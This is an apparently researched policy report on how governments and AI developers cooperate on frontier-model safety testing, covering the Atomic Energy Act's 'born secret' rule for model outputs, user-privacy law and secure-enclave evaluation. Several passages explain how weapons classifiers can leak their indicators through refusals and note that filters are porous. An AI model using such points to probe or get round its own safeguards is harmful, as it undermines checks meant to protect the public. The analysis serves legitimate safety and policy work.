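A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, is a contract between a federal laboratory and an outside partner for a specified research project. The Stevenson-Wydler Technology Innovation Act, as amended in 1986, sets the basic rules. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and intellectual property, but it cannot pay the partner. The partner can contribute all of these as well as money.

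The statute sets rules on inventions and confidentiality that the published accounts of CAISI's memoranda leave open. The partner can generally keep the rights to anything its employees invent under the agreement, while the government receives a licence to use it. The partner also gets the option of a licence to anything the laboratory's employees invent under the agreement. The laboratory may not disclose trade secrets that the partner supplies, and it may withhold results of the joint work for up to five years if they would have counted as confidential had they come from the partner. A company worried about the release of CAISI's own test scores would therefore be better protected under a CRADA than under a memorandum.

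NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (CRADA), a template for research consortia at its cyber security centre, covers proprietary information and publication in a single article. Its definition of proprietary information can include data that the parties create under the agreement. Under the template, NIST may use contractors and accepts no responsibility for their conduct, which is a risk for members sharing sensitive material. Members can request the contractors' names. CAISI's CRADAs may have different terms.

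CAISI uses this form mainly with organisations that study AI models, according to NIST's slides. Its partners under CRADAs and data transfer agreements include the evaluation group METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, RAND, Carnegie Mellon University and Scale AI. Scale AI's DualChem benchmark came out of its partnership with CAISI. The partners give CAISI access to private test questions and data on how AI is spreading through the economy. CAISI can improve the tests and share the new versions.

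More than 290 organisations have signed a CRADA through NIST's AI Consortium. In 2026, NIST restarted the consortium's group on chemical and biological security, where members share ways of testing models. The group is open to any organisation with relevant technical skills, which makes it useful for comparing methods but a poor place to discuss a dangerous finding.

NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* describes another CRADA, this one with a non-profit software developer. It covers research on ways to test AI systems while keeping the data, the model or the test confidential. If this works, an agency could test a model with secret questions without showing them to the developer, and the developer would not have to hand over a copy of the model. The agreement is for research, so it does not show that these methods are ready for use with weapons secrets.

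NIST has not explained why CAISI uses memoranda with frontier developers and CRADAs with most others. A plausible reason is that a CRADA needs a defined research plan, while a new model may arrive at short notice and raise questions nobody planned for. A memorandum is quicker to adapt but gives each side less to rely on. CRADAs usually let either party leave on written notice, with confidentiality duties continuing afterwards.

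### Purchase contracts and informal work

In a purchase contract, the government pays to use a product. It normally gets a licence and does not own the model. It can usually test the product and keep its findings private. Under the standard federal purchasing rules, the government can end a contract for its own convenience, but the supplier has no matching right. The Pentagon can also buy technology through "other transactions", agreements that are exempt from most of those rules, so the two sides negotiate the exit terms.

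A binding contract protects a restriction only as far as it settles who can make exceptions. This was at issue in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, though the Pentagon's agreements with AI developers are not fully public. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* reported, citing an unnamed source, that the Pentagon offered Anthropic terms that included some of the company's language on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic thought these terms did too little to stop the Pentagon from setting the restrictions aside when it judged this necessary. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company's agreement reflected its principles and asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer.

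CAISI also has a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, so CAISI's test results may influence which models agencies buy. That would give a developer a commercial reason to cooperate, and perhaps a reason to be careful about what it shows CAISI.

Informal work, such as Anthropic's initial consultations with the two institutes, has no standard terms. An agency's specialist might comment on a draft policy, or a company might ask which part of a biology test looks out of date. This suits an early stage, when neither side knows whether the other has anything useful to offer. Unless they have signed a separate agreement, either side can stop at any time, and the company relies mainly on general trade secret law for protection. The relationship may also depend on a few people and end when one of them changes jobs.

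The legal form of the NNSA's work with Anthropic is not public. Anthropic calls it a partnership, which could mean anything from a signed research agreement to regular meetings. Outsiders cannot tell who owns the list of risk indicators, or whether Anthropic could keep using it if the NNSA objected.

### Britain and the European Union

UK AISI also relies on voluntary agreements, and no British law requires a developer to give it a model before release. The detailed terms of its testing for Anthropic and OpenAI are not public. The institute is better placed and better funded than CAISI. Transformer describes it as the British government's main office for overseeing frontier AI, and ABC News puts its budget at about eight times CAISI's. OpenAI's account suggests that an agency with no power to demand access can still get a great deal of it if the developer finds its work useful.

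The European Union can require safety measures that Britain and the United States ask developers to take voluntarily. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The code of practice that accompanies the Act lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and cyber attacks among the risks to assess.

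Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. It must state the purpose of the request and set a deadline. If the information is not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. This can include access to source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can demand that the developer reduce risks, or restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these powers only since 2 August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how it will use them.

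The European Commission can demand a report on nuclear risk but may struggle to tell whether the report addresses the right questions. It has no counterpart to the NNSA's weapons laboratories, and the EU's member states keep responsibility for national security. A developer under investigation also has reason to hand over only what the law requires, whereas Anthropic volunteered prototypes, live scores and daily contact. However, the Commission can insist on answers from a company that finds testing inconvenient, which is when a voluntary agreement is least useful. Its staff must protect trade secrets, so the information it obtains will not necessarily be published.

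The table compares these arrangements. Where the text of an agreement is not public, the entries rely on what the parties have disclosed.

| Form | Access given | Bindingness | Publication | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing agreement | Models before and after release, often with reduced safeguards; waiver of terms of service | 2024 memoranda reportedly not binding; later terms not public | Results shared confidentially; public reports reportedly paused in June 2026 | Apparently open to either side; terms not public |
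| CRADA | Staff, equipment, data or tests named in the research plan | Binding contract under a federal statute | Partner's secrets protected; some joint results can stay confidential for up to five years | Usually by written notice |
| Purchase contract | Use of the product under a licence | Binding | Government can usually keep its own tests private; contract terms often not public | Government can usually end it for convenience; supplier usually cannot |
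| Informal work | Whatever each side offers | None, unless the parties sign something else | No standard rule | At any time |
| UK AISI testing agreement | Prototypes, models with guardrails removed, internal policies and monitoring data | Voluntary; detailed terms not public | Companies have published accounts of the work; detailed terms not public | Apparently open to either side; terms not public |
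| EU AI Act | Documents and information on demand; the model itself for an evaluation | Law, with fines | Commission must protect trade secrets | Only by leaving the EU market |

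## What a government may tell a company about secret weapons knowledge

Signing an agreement with a government agency does not entitle a company to receive nuclear secrets. NNSA specialists must still obey the Atomic Energy Act when they discuss weapons with a developer. The developer must obey it too, even if it has never received a secret, because the Act can cover what its staff work out from public sources. It is unsettled whether the Act also covers information that a model derives.

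### Information that is "born secret"

President Truman signed the first Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. The act created a category of secret information called Restricted Data. This covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data the government has removed from the category.

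This makes secrecy the default. Read literally, the definition includes the physics of an ordinary power station, and students can learn about control rods only because the government has released that knowledge. Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, whoever creates it. Under the Department of Energy's rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), new information that fits the definition is presumed to be Restricted Data until the head of the department's Office of Classification decides whether it is.

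Under ordinary secrecy classification, by contrast, information is open until an official decides, under a presidential order, that it needs protection. The official can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, and the secrecy normally ends on a set date or after a set event. Restricted Data has no such expiry. Only the U.S. Department of Energy's own reviewers can release a document that contains it, according to the department's *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data* (2018), a guide for officials who review secret documents.

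The rule applies to companies as well as individuals. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that a person who discloses Restricted Data can go to prison if they intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens, as the government did in 1979.

### The Progressive case

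Howard Morland, a freelance writer who had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry, spent six months figuring out how a hydrogen bomb works. He never held a security clearance. He read public sources, toured weapons plants with the Department of Energy's permission and interviewed its employees, usually telling them what he was doing. When a congressman sent the department some questions about plutonium production on Morland's behalf, the department declared the questions secret.

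*The Progressive*, a small political magazine, sent Morland's article to the department in February 1979 and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The editors refused, and the government sued.

The editors argued that any diligent person could find the same facts. One of their experts said under oath that a competent physicist could derive the contents of the editors' article from an encyclopedia entry. The government replied that the editors' article contained some unpublished information, and that even public facts can become dangerous when combined.

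In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin barred the magazine on 26 March from publishing the technical portions of the article while the case continued. He found that some of the information had appeared in "scattered public sources", but that the article was more complete and accurate than anything in print. He doubted that it was a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry to build, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid unproductive approaches and build one sooner. He also considered a mistake in the magazine's favor worse than one against it, because a court could later correct a wrong done to the magazine but nobody could reverse a nuclear war.

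Meanwhile, other people were reaching similar conclusions. Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, described his own design in a letter to a senator, which a Wisconsin newspaper printed in September. The government then dropped its case as pointless. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) consists of little more than the word "dismissed", so no appeals court ruled on the doctrine. Morland's article came out in November.

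Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained that the government's sworn statements in the lawsuit had tacitly confirmed that Morland's design was substantially correct, which readers could not have learned from public sources.

Parker (2009) writes in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* that Warren's opinion still provides precedent for later decisions about secrecy. Zhang and Henderson point out that it is not binding, so another judge may find it persuasive but is free to ignore it. The opinion is also narrower than its reputation, because Warren found that the article contained concepts missing from the public literature and so did not have to decide what happens when every fact is public and only the arrangement is new.

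### When a model works it out

Morland spent six months collecting scattered facts, noticing what was missing and guessing the rest. A language model can do much of this quickly, and one of its answers might include a correct detail of weapon design that nobody has published.

If a model produced a bomb design, Zhang and Henderson think there is a high chance that the law would treat this as communicating Restricted Data, even if the model used only public sources. The definition does not depend on who the author is. They give the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976 from public information, and whose work the government then made secret. Zhang and Henderson add that if anyone can download a model's weights and retrieve a bomb design from them, the weights themselves may be born secret. The developer of a closed model can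 filter its answers, so perhaps only the answers are born secret. But Zhang and Henderson also describe such filters as fairly porous, which weakens this distinction.

Using only published documents may not protect a developer either. During the *Progressive* case, a researcher found two detailed weapons reports on the shelves of the Los Alamos library. Warren refused to lift his order, because the government had released the reports by mistake and this did not put them in the public domain. A model's training data could easily include such a document, and the developer would have no way to recognise it.

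Under the Code of Federal Regulations, when someone in the United States generates information privately, without a government contract, the secretary of energy or the deputy secretary must decide in writing whether it is Restricted Data, and neither can delegate the decision. A developer could therefore argue that its model's answer is not Restricted Data until one of them has signed. The Department of Energy could reply that the signature only confirms a status the information already had, and that the presumption of secrecy applies in the meantime. The rule gives some support to both readings.

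The First Amendment may also protect the text. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that it probably covers what people write with the help of language models, although the models themselves have no speech rights. The paper is about whether the government could make AI research secret, but the same test would apply here. Courts presume that an order forbidding publication is unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Judge Warren thought that an article on the hydrogen bomb met this test. A judge might be harder to convince that a model's answer meets it if anyone could get that answer again by asking the same question.

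A prosecutor would also need to prove a state of mind. A court would not recognise one in a model, so the case would depend on what the developer or the user believed. On Zhang and Henderson's reading, Warren inferred the editors' "reason to believe" from the harm the information could do. They suggest that a developer's public warnings could count against it in the same way, and quote Anthropic's October 2024 statement that serious risks in this area were now substantially closer. If they are right, the law gives companies a reason to keep quiet about their test results. But a developer that had worked with the NNSA to block dangerous answers would at least have good evidence that it did not expect anyone to receive them.

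No court has yet applied the doctrine to a model's answer, and the practical difficulty would arrive long before any trial.

A company's tester without a clearance who gets an alarming answer about weapon design cannot tell whether it is right, because a confidently made-up answer looks much like a real secret. Asking the NNSA may not help, since a specialist who calls the answer wrong rules out one design, and declining to discuss it hints that it is right. For this reason, the Department of Energy has a "no comment" policy, under which people with access to Restricted Data do not confirm the accuracy of secrets that turn up in public. Meanwhile, the answer stays in the company's logs and backups, where staff in several countries may be able to open it. Deleting it would remove evidence that engineers need to fix the model, but keeping it may mean storing a nuclear secret on an ordinary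 server.

The U.S. Department of Energy tells government reviewers in a similar position to refer any doubtful document to the department rather than judge it themselves. It would rather receive a hundred needless referrals than miss one real secret, and reviewers face no penalty for a needless one. A company could do much the same by isolating the answer, limiting who sees it and asking the NNSA for a secure way to hand it over. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish a clear process and thresholds, because private conversations with officials may work for a handful of large companies but not for smaller ones. They also ask whether restricting information is still the right tool if ordinary people can use models to reconstruct secrets, and suggest that governments may need to focus more on the later steps towards a weapon.

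### Why a list of warning signs can be sensitive

Pieces of information that are harmless separately can become sensitive when someone lists them together. Specialists call this the compilation problem, and the department's rule has a section on secrecy "by association or compilation". The problem affects safeguards because a list of what to block also shows readers which information matters.

An invented example shows how much a warning sign can reveal. A bakery sells ginger biscuits that nobody can copy. The secret is that the dough rests for forty hours in a cool cellar. The owner wants the shop assistants to notice rivals who are trying to learn the secret, but doesn't want the assistants to know it themselves.

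The baker could name a topic and ask her assistants to report anyone who wants to know how the biscuits are made. This gives nothing away, but they would report half the customers. She could instead describe a pattern: someone who asks about preparation times, then storage, then figures for thousands of biscuits, but never asks what they taste like. The assistants would report far fewer people and still not know about the forty hours or the cellar, though they might suspect that storage matters. Or she could tell them to report anyone who mentions resting dough for forty hours, which would catch the most advanced rival but reveal the recipe to every assistant.

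Suppose that making the biscuits takes forty steps, and the owner lists the four that a rival is most likely to get wrong. All four are in any cookbook, but a rival who finds the list can ignore the other thirty-six. If each step takes a month to investigate, the list cuts the work from more than three years to four months. Warren feared that Morland's article would give the same kind of help to a country building a hydrogen bomb.

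The owner could hide the four steps among twenty decoys. The length of the U.S. Department of Energy's public guide gives similar protection. The guide lists more than fifteen pages of key words, many of them ordinary, each with the context in which it matters. A reviewer who reads "barrier" in a document about uranium production should refer the document, but the word is harmless in a document about fences and locks. The department states that the guide will not help anyone determine what is secret.

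A long list protects the secret but is less precise. The department can accept many needless referrals because trained reviewers read each document. A classifier built from such a list would flag many harmless conversations, so a developer needs a shorter, more exact list, which reveals more of the secret.

Users can also learn what is on the list from how a safeguard behaves. If a model answers nineteen similar questions and refuses the twentieth, the refusal shows which question is sensitive. A classifier that silently flags conversations for review reveals less, but the user gets the answer before the review.

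### Sharing less than the secret

Agencies and companies can work around these limits in several ways, each with a different drawback. Shareable indicators, like those the NNSA gave Anthropic, are the most direct, because engineers can use them on ordinary computers. But without the secret reasons behind the indicators, a company may struggle to extend them when a new model can give dangerous help that nobody anticipated.

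Alternatively, some of the company's staff could obtain clearances. Access to Restricted Data at the Secret or Top Secret level requires the Department of Energy's Q clearance, which follows a full background investigation. The lower L clearance involves lighter checks and covers only the Confidential level. The clearance process has caused delays before. After 1946, soldiers who handled nuclear weapons needed Q clearances, but they changed posts too often for the process to keep up. Congress responded in 1954 by creating a second category for information about the military use of nuclear weapons and letting the armed forces handle that information under their own clearances. This category is called Formerly Restricted Data, although the information is still secret. Under the U.S. Code (2019), the government can share it with another country only under a cooperation agreement.

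AI companies would probably have the same trouble as the army, because their engineers change jobs often and many are not US citizens, which generally makes them ineligible for clearances. Cleared employees also cannot tell their colleagues what they learn. *The Progressive*'s lawyers obtained Q clearances and attended the secret hearings, but could not tell their clients what they had heard. Morland and the editors refused clearances because they would have had to sign agreements limiting what they could publish. A cleared engineer could tell an agency whether its advice was workable, but could not put the secret part into a classifier that runs on ordinary servers.

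A third approach is to test the model where the secrets are kept, as the NNSA did with Claude in a top secret environment. The company has to provide a copy of the model or a secure connection to it, the laboratory needs computers powerful enough to run the tests, and both have to repeat the work for each new model. The company's engineers may also be unable to see the most useful transcripts.

The government can also share only a result, such as a pass, a fail or an overall score. This reveals the least, but a company that fails does not learn what to fix and has no way to challenge a mistaken result.

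Even verdicts add up. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the number of possibilities, so twenty answers to well-chosen questions can pick out one possibility from about a million:

2^20 = 1,048,576

An agency can guard against this by choosing the questions itself, limiting the number of rounds or giving one score for a whole batch. The NNSA's checks on Anthropic's few hundred test prompts probably revealed less than the arithmetic suggests, because the prompts were clear examples with answers that everyone expected.

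| Method | Main cost | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Shareable indicators | Specialists' time to write and review a list | The secret reasons, and the most exact warning signs |
| Cleared company staff | Background investigations and secrecy agreements | Discussion with the colleagues who build the safeguards |
| Tests in a secret facility | Secure computers, access to the model, new tests for each model | Transcripts that engineers could learn from |
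| Verdict only | Little for the company; specialists' time for the agency | The explanation, and the chance to dispute it |

A government's verdict on a model is more useful for deciding whether to release it than for building a safeguard. For a classifier, the most sensible combination is secure tests followed by shareable indicators, which is what the NNSA and Anthropic used.

### Should companies have this access at all?

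Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, worries about private firms gaining access to sensitive government data through such partnerships. Her concern is reasonable because a company could lose secrets to hackers or departing staff, or use what it learns to win government contracts.

The worry is strongest for cleared staff, who would know secrets. They would face prison for disclosing them, but it would be hard to keep a general understanding of weapons work from influencing the products they build. The worry is weaker for a list that the government has written for people without clearances, although even that list deserves protection because of the compilation problem. Tests in a government facility mostly avoid the worry, as long as the secret questions and answers stay there.

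The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) criticises AI developers for investing in the nuclear companies they want to power their data centres, and warns that this may create conflicts of interest that weaken safety culture. The report is about reactors, not weapons secrets, so it is not evidence that any developer has misused what the NNSA shared. But the possible conflicts of interest give the agency a reason to name the employees who may see its indicators and to forbid the company from using those indicators for anything except safeguards.

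## What a company may show a government about its users

The NNSA checked Anthropic's classifier only on synthetic prompts, so it could not judge for itself how the classifier performed on real traffic. To do that, a government partner needs information about real users, and the law treats aggregate totals very differently from users' conversations or names.

### What a government partner might ask for

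The table starts with the least intrusive information.

| What the company shares | What the government could check | What it still could not tell |
|---|---|---|
| Results on synthetic prompts | Whether the classifier's labels match its experts' judgement | How the classifier handles real users |
| Counts of flags | How often the classifier flags conversations, and whether flags jump after a news event | Whether any particular flag was right |
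| Excerpts without names | Why the classifier makes mistakes, and how people disguise requests | What the person asked before and after |
| Full conversations | Whether harmless-looking questions add up to a weapons project | Whether the person could carry it out |
| The user's identity | Whether the person has relevant training, materials or associates | What the person asked other companies' models |

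A government agency needs a user's name only if it wants to investigate that person. If it only wants to help improve a classifier, it can learn a lot from counts. For example, if Anthropic reported how many conversations it had flagged and how many of those its reviewers found concerning, the NNSA could calculate the classifier's precision, provided it trusted the reviewers. Missed conversations are harder to study because someone has to read a sample of the traffic that the classifier passed as benign, and almost everyone in that sample will be innocent.

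Removing the user's name from an excerpt protects the user less than it seems to, because an agency could try to get a warrant ordering the company to identify who typed it. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes a child exploitation case in which investigators knew a suspect only by an online username. He had told an undercover investigator about two of his ChatGPT prompts, one of which asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. In September 2025, federal authorities obtained a warrant that ordered OpenAI to identify the user who had typed that prompt.

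### The Stored Communications Act

The main US limit on volunteering this information is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. Under section 2702, a company that offers a communication service to the public may not knowingly disclose the contents of its users' messages to anyone unless an exception applies. It also needs an exception to give the government customer records, such as names and login times, but it may give those records to another company. If the Act covers chatbots, a developer could give a competitor the name of a user it had banned, but would need an exception to give that name to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA).

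A company can probably give a government a count covering thousands of users, because the count doesn't disclose anyone's messages or describe a particular customer. An anonymised excerpt still contains part of a message, and the Act has no exception for excerpts with the name removed.

The most relevant exception allows a company to disclose messages or records to a government body if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. A user's threat to release a nerve agent tomorrow clearly meets this test. A user who has spent three months asking about uranium enrichment may be more dangerous in the long run, but it is harder to argue that the danger requires disclosure without delay. The company may have the only evidence but no clear right to share it, and the police cannot apply for a warrant if they have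 never heard of this person.

Other exceptions help less. Users can consent to disclosure, and companies usually try to obtain this consent through their privacy policies, but *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) notes that whether this is legally sufficient is often in question. A company may also disclose what is necessary to protect its own rights or property, but this exception fits an attack on its servers better than a question about weapons. It may give the police messages that it obtained inadvertently and that appear to concern a crime, but it would be hard to call the discovery inadvertent if the company runs a classifier to look for such messages.

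The attorney general must report to Congress each year the number of accounts from which the Justice Department received emergency disclosures. That count would not include disclosures made only to the NNSA.

Congress wrote the Act long before chatbots existed, so lawyers have to argue by analogy. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that the Act covers both prompts and answers. For more than 20 years, courts have treated data sent between a browser and a website as an electronic communication, even though only a computer receives it, and they have counted search queries as contents. The agent who sought the Sherlock Holmes warrant also cited the Act, although Pfefferkorn concedes that the wording may have come from a template. Lawyers on a panel described in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* agreed that the Act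 probably covers many chatbots.

The Act's text leaves some doubt about how far it protects AI chats. It lets the intended recipient of a message consent to disclosure, and a developer could claim to be the recipient of whatever people type to its model. Courts will probably resist this claim, because accepting it would leave the contents of AI chats with almost no protection under the Act. The Act's rule for storage and processing services also applies only to providers that aren't allowed to access the messages for other purposes. Many AI developers reserve the right to train on users' chats, so the rule may not cover them.

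### When a company becomes the government's agent

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but only by the government and its agents. A company can therefore scan its own service without a warrant. If a court decided that the company was scanning on the government's behalf, the scan could be unconstitutional, and a judge could exclude the evidence it produced from a criminal trial.

What a company may show a government depends on whether users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chats. The Supreme Court held in the 1970s that people lose that expectation in information they voluntarily give to a third party such as a bank, but it has since made exceptions for mobile phones. In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, it ruled that police conduct a search when they obtain a person's location history from a company. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer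 (2026), Justice Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", even if they opted in to Google's location history. The Court did not decide whether the warrant was reasonable (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy*, 2026).

*Chatrie* was about location data. In May, the Congressional Research Service had found no federal ruling on whether the Fourth Amendment protects chatbot histories. People often tell a chatbot things more private than where they have been, so *Chatrie* makes protection more likely. But Pfefferkorn expected years of litigation over how the decision applies to AI, because many lower courts had read the Supreme Court's previous ruling on phone data narrowly.

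Courts have most often considered whether a company is a government agent in cases about child abuse images. Federal law requires online services to report such images when they know about them, but not to search for them. The reports go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that must pass them to federal law enforcement.

AOL's email filter computed a hash, or digital fingerprint, for each image and compared it with the hashes of images that its employees had already judged to be child pornography. One of the four images attached to an email from Walter Ackerman matched. AOL stopped the email and reported it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), where an analyst opened the email and looked at all four images.

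The Tenth Circuit held in *United States v. Ackerman* (2016) that the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) was part of the government for Fourth Amendment purposes. Congress had given it more than a dozen duties, up to 75% of its budget came from federal funds, and it had legal powers that no private person has. The court added that NCMEC would count as the government's agent even if it were private. The government may repeat a private party's search without a warrant, but NCMEC had gone further by opening an email and attachments that, Courthouse News reported, no one at AOL had viewed.

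While *Ackerman* concerned the organisation that received the report, the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Carsten Rosenow* (2022) concerned the companies that did the searching. Yahoo had investigated users who were buying child abuse material and met the FBI several times to discuss what it found. Facebook searched Rosenow's account automatically because an FBI subpoena mentioned child safety. An FBI agent later acknowledged that this had given her information she would otherwise have needed a warrant to get. The court still held that both companies had acted privately, because a duty to report is different from a duty to search. One judge dissented about Yahoo because she thought its reasons for searching depended on the government's enforcement of criminal law.

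Courts ask whether the government knew of the search and accepted it, and whether the company meant to help law enforcement or pursue its own ends. The NNSA did more than accept Anthropic's scanning, because it supplied the risk indicators. But Anthropic had its own reasons to keep Claude from helping with weapons, and it chose to run the classifier, so the Ninth Circuit would probably treat the scanning as private. It would be less likely to do so if the agency chose which accounts to scan, set the score at which the classifier flags a conversation, or received every flag.

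The fact that the partnership is voluntary is only a partial defence. In a 1989 case about drug tests, the Supreme Court treated private railroads as government agents even for tests that federal rules allowed but did not require. It looked at how far the government had encouraged, endorsed and taken part in the testing. The Tenth Circuit relied on this case to conclude that a company can be a government agent even if it has its own motives. Anthropic and OpenAI are based in the Ninth Circuit, but prosecutors could charge a user elsewhere in the country, as they did with Ackerman in Kansas.

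### Where the comparison fits badly

A matching hash makes it nearly certain that someone at the company has already seen the image and judged it illegal. A classifier only estimates what a conversation is about, and most of its flags may be false. An official who opened a flagged conversation that no employee had read would learn far more than the company knew, much as the NCMEC analyst did. A company can reduce this problem by having an employee read the conversation first and sharing only what the employee read, if the Stored Communications Act allows it to share anything.

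A reporting duty for weapons conversations is harder to write than one for child abuse images. Possessing such an image is a crime in itself, but asking how a reactor works is legal, so the company would have to judge what the user intended.

In another respect, *Ackerman* may be too favourable to AI developers. AOL's employees chose the images that its filter looked for, whereas NNSA specialists wrote the indicators for Anthropic's classifier. A defence lawyer could argue that the government designed the search and left a company to carry it out. But the NNSA received no users' conversations during the testing that Anthropic described, so it produced no evidence against anyone that a court could exclude.

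### European limits

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to American developers that offer their models to people in the EU. It requires a lawful basis for sharing personal data, and an excerpt without a name still counts as personal data if someone could reasonably work out who wrote it. Under the preamble, a company may have a legitimate interest in reporting possible crimes or threats to public security in individual cases, but this would not obviously justify a steady supply of flagged chats. Under Article 48, a foreign court order or agency demand does not by itself justify a transfer unless it rests on an international agreement, though the company may have other legal grounds. OpenAI (2026) accordingly tells agencies outside Ireland to use government-to-government channels for most requests about European users, whose data an Irish subsidiary handles. The Digital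 Services Act, by contrast, requires hosting services to notify the authorities promptly if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, though it is still unclear whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service.

### Referring users to the police

OpenAI releases conversations to US authorities only in response to a warrant or its equivalent, except in emergencies. It normally tells the user before complying with a request, unless the law forbids it. Pfefferkorn describes xAI's policy as more ambiguous because it mentions a subpoena, a court order or a warrant without specifying which one is required to release a conversation. Waldvogel and De Vynck report in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* that OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to authorities in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier.

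OpenAI also refers some users to the police without being asked. *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* (Al-Sibai) quotes the company as saying that a small trained team reviews the conversations of users planning to harm others.

A mass shooting in Canada tested this policy in February 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that police believed Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, had killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account the previous June, and the company banned it after reviewers decided that it broke the rules. OpenAI did not tell the police because it saw no credible and imminent plan. She had also used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

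In a letter to the Canadian government on 26 February, OpenAI's O'Leary (2026) wrote that the company had made its referral criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI will consider a referral. OpenAI would have referred the June account under the new criteria. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

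Under the new criteria, OpenAI still looks for a risk of imminent violence, and the letter does not mention weapons development, which can take years. OpenAI also cannot change what the Stored Communications Act allows by changing its own rules. If the Act applies, the company still needs a good-faith belief that there is an emergency, and that belief may be harder to justify when a user has said nothing about when or how they would act.

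The shooting led to calls for a legal duty to report. In The New York Times' *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), the head of Maiden Labs, a non-profit that studies AI risk, proposed reports like those that banks file on suspicious transactions. Yahoo's security chief objected that companies might become de facto government agents. *Rosenow* suggests that this objection is overstated for a duty that covers only what a company happens to find, though it would be much stronger against a duty to search. A former FBI agent objected that the police might receive more reports than they could use. This is a serious problem for weapons classifiers because so many of their flags could be false.

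De Mello Barreto points out that a duty to report may also discourage companies from looking at users' chats. Companies could run models on users' own devices or use encryption that keeps them from reading the chats.

*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) proposes that a panel of independent experts decide the difficult cases. Such a panel would be useful in weapons cases, since few police officers could judge a conversation about uranium enrichment. But many qualified experts work for the government, so the panel might give officials the access to private chats that current law restricts.

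A government can also start with a prompt and ask the company who typed it. An agency could take a phrase from its own risk indicators and seek a warrant for every account that had used it. OpenAI's policy requires requests to identify accounts unambiguously, but the Sherlock Holmes warrant shows that a prompt can be enough to identify an account. Pfefferkorn recalls that Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer similar warrants. An AI developer could similarly protect its users by deleting chats sooner, but that would make it harder to spot a weapons project carried out over several months.

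### Checking without seeing the data

The government and a developer can sometimes run a test together while each keeps its data hidden from the other. CAISI and OpenMined, a non-profit, signed an agreement in March 2026 under which they research ways to do this. The work builds on OpenMined's PySyft software, which lets researchers analyse data that they cannot see or copy. NIST announced the aims of the work but no results.

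*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an earlier pilot with staff from Anthropic and UK AISI. It used a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read. Each organisation put its confidential material on its own server, along with a fake version in the same format. A researcher wrote the test using the fakes, and both organisations read and approved the code. The real model and questions then went to the enclave encrypted. The enclave ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

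The pilot hid the model's weights and the test questions, but not the model's architecture. It used no secret material. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows from a biology dataset stood in for UK AISI's questions. The process took about 28 minutes, including just over one minute for the transfer and computation. The pilot therefore shows that two organisations can agree on a joint test fairly quickly, but it provides little evidence about whether the method would protect a frontier model or a weapons secret.

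Both sides still have to trust the chip and the service that confirms which software is running on it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that existing AI chips may not be secure against a well-resourced state, which is a particular concern for a developer whose partner is a government. The government also needs to know that the model in the enclave is the one the public uses. The paper suggests checking that the code and weights are the same in both places.

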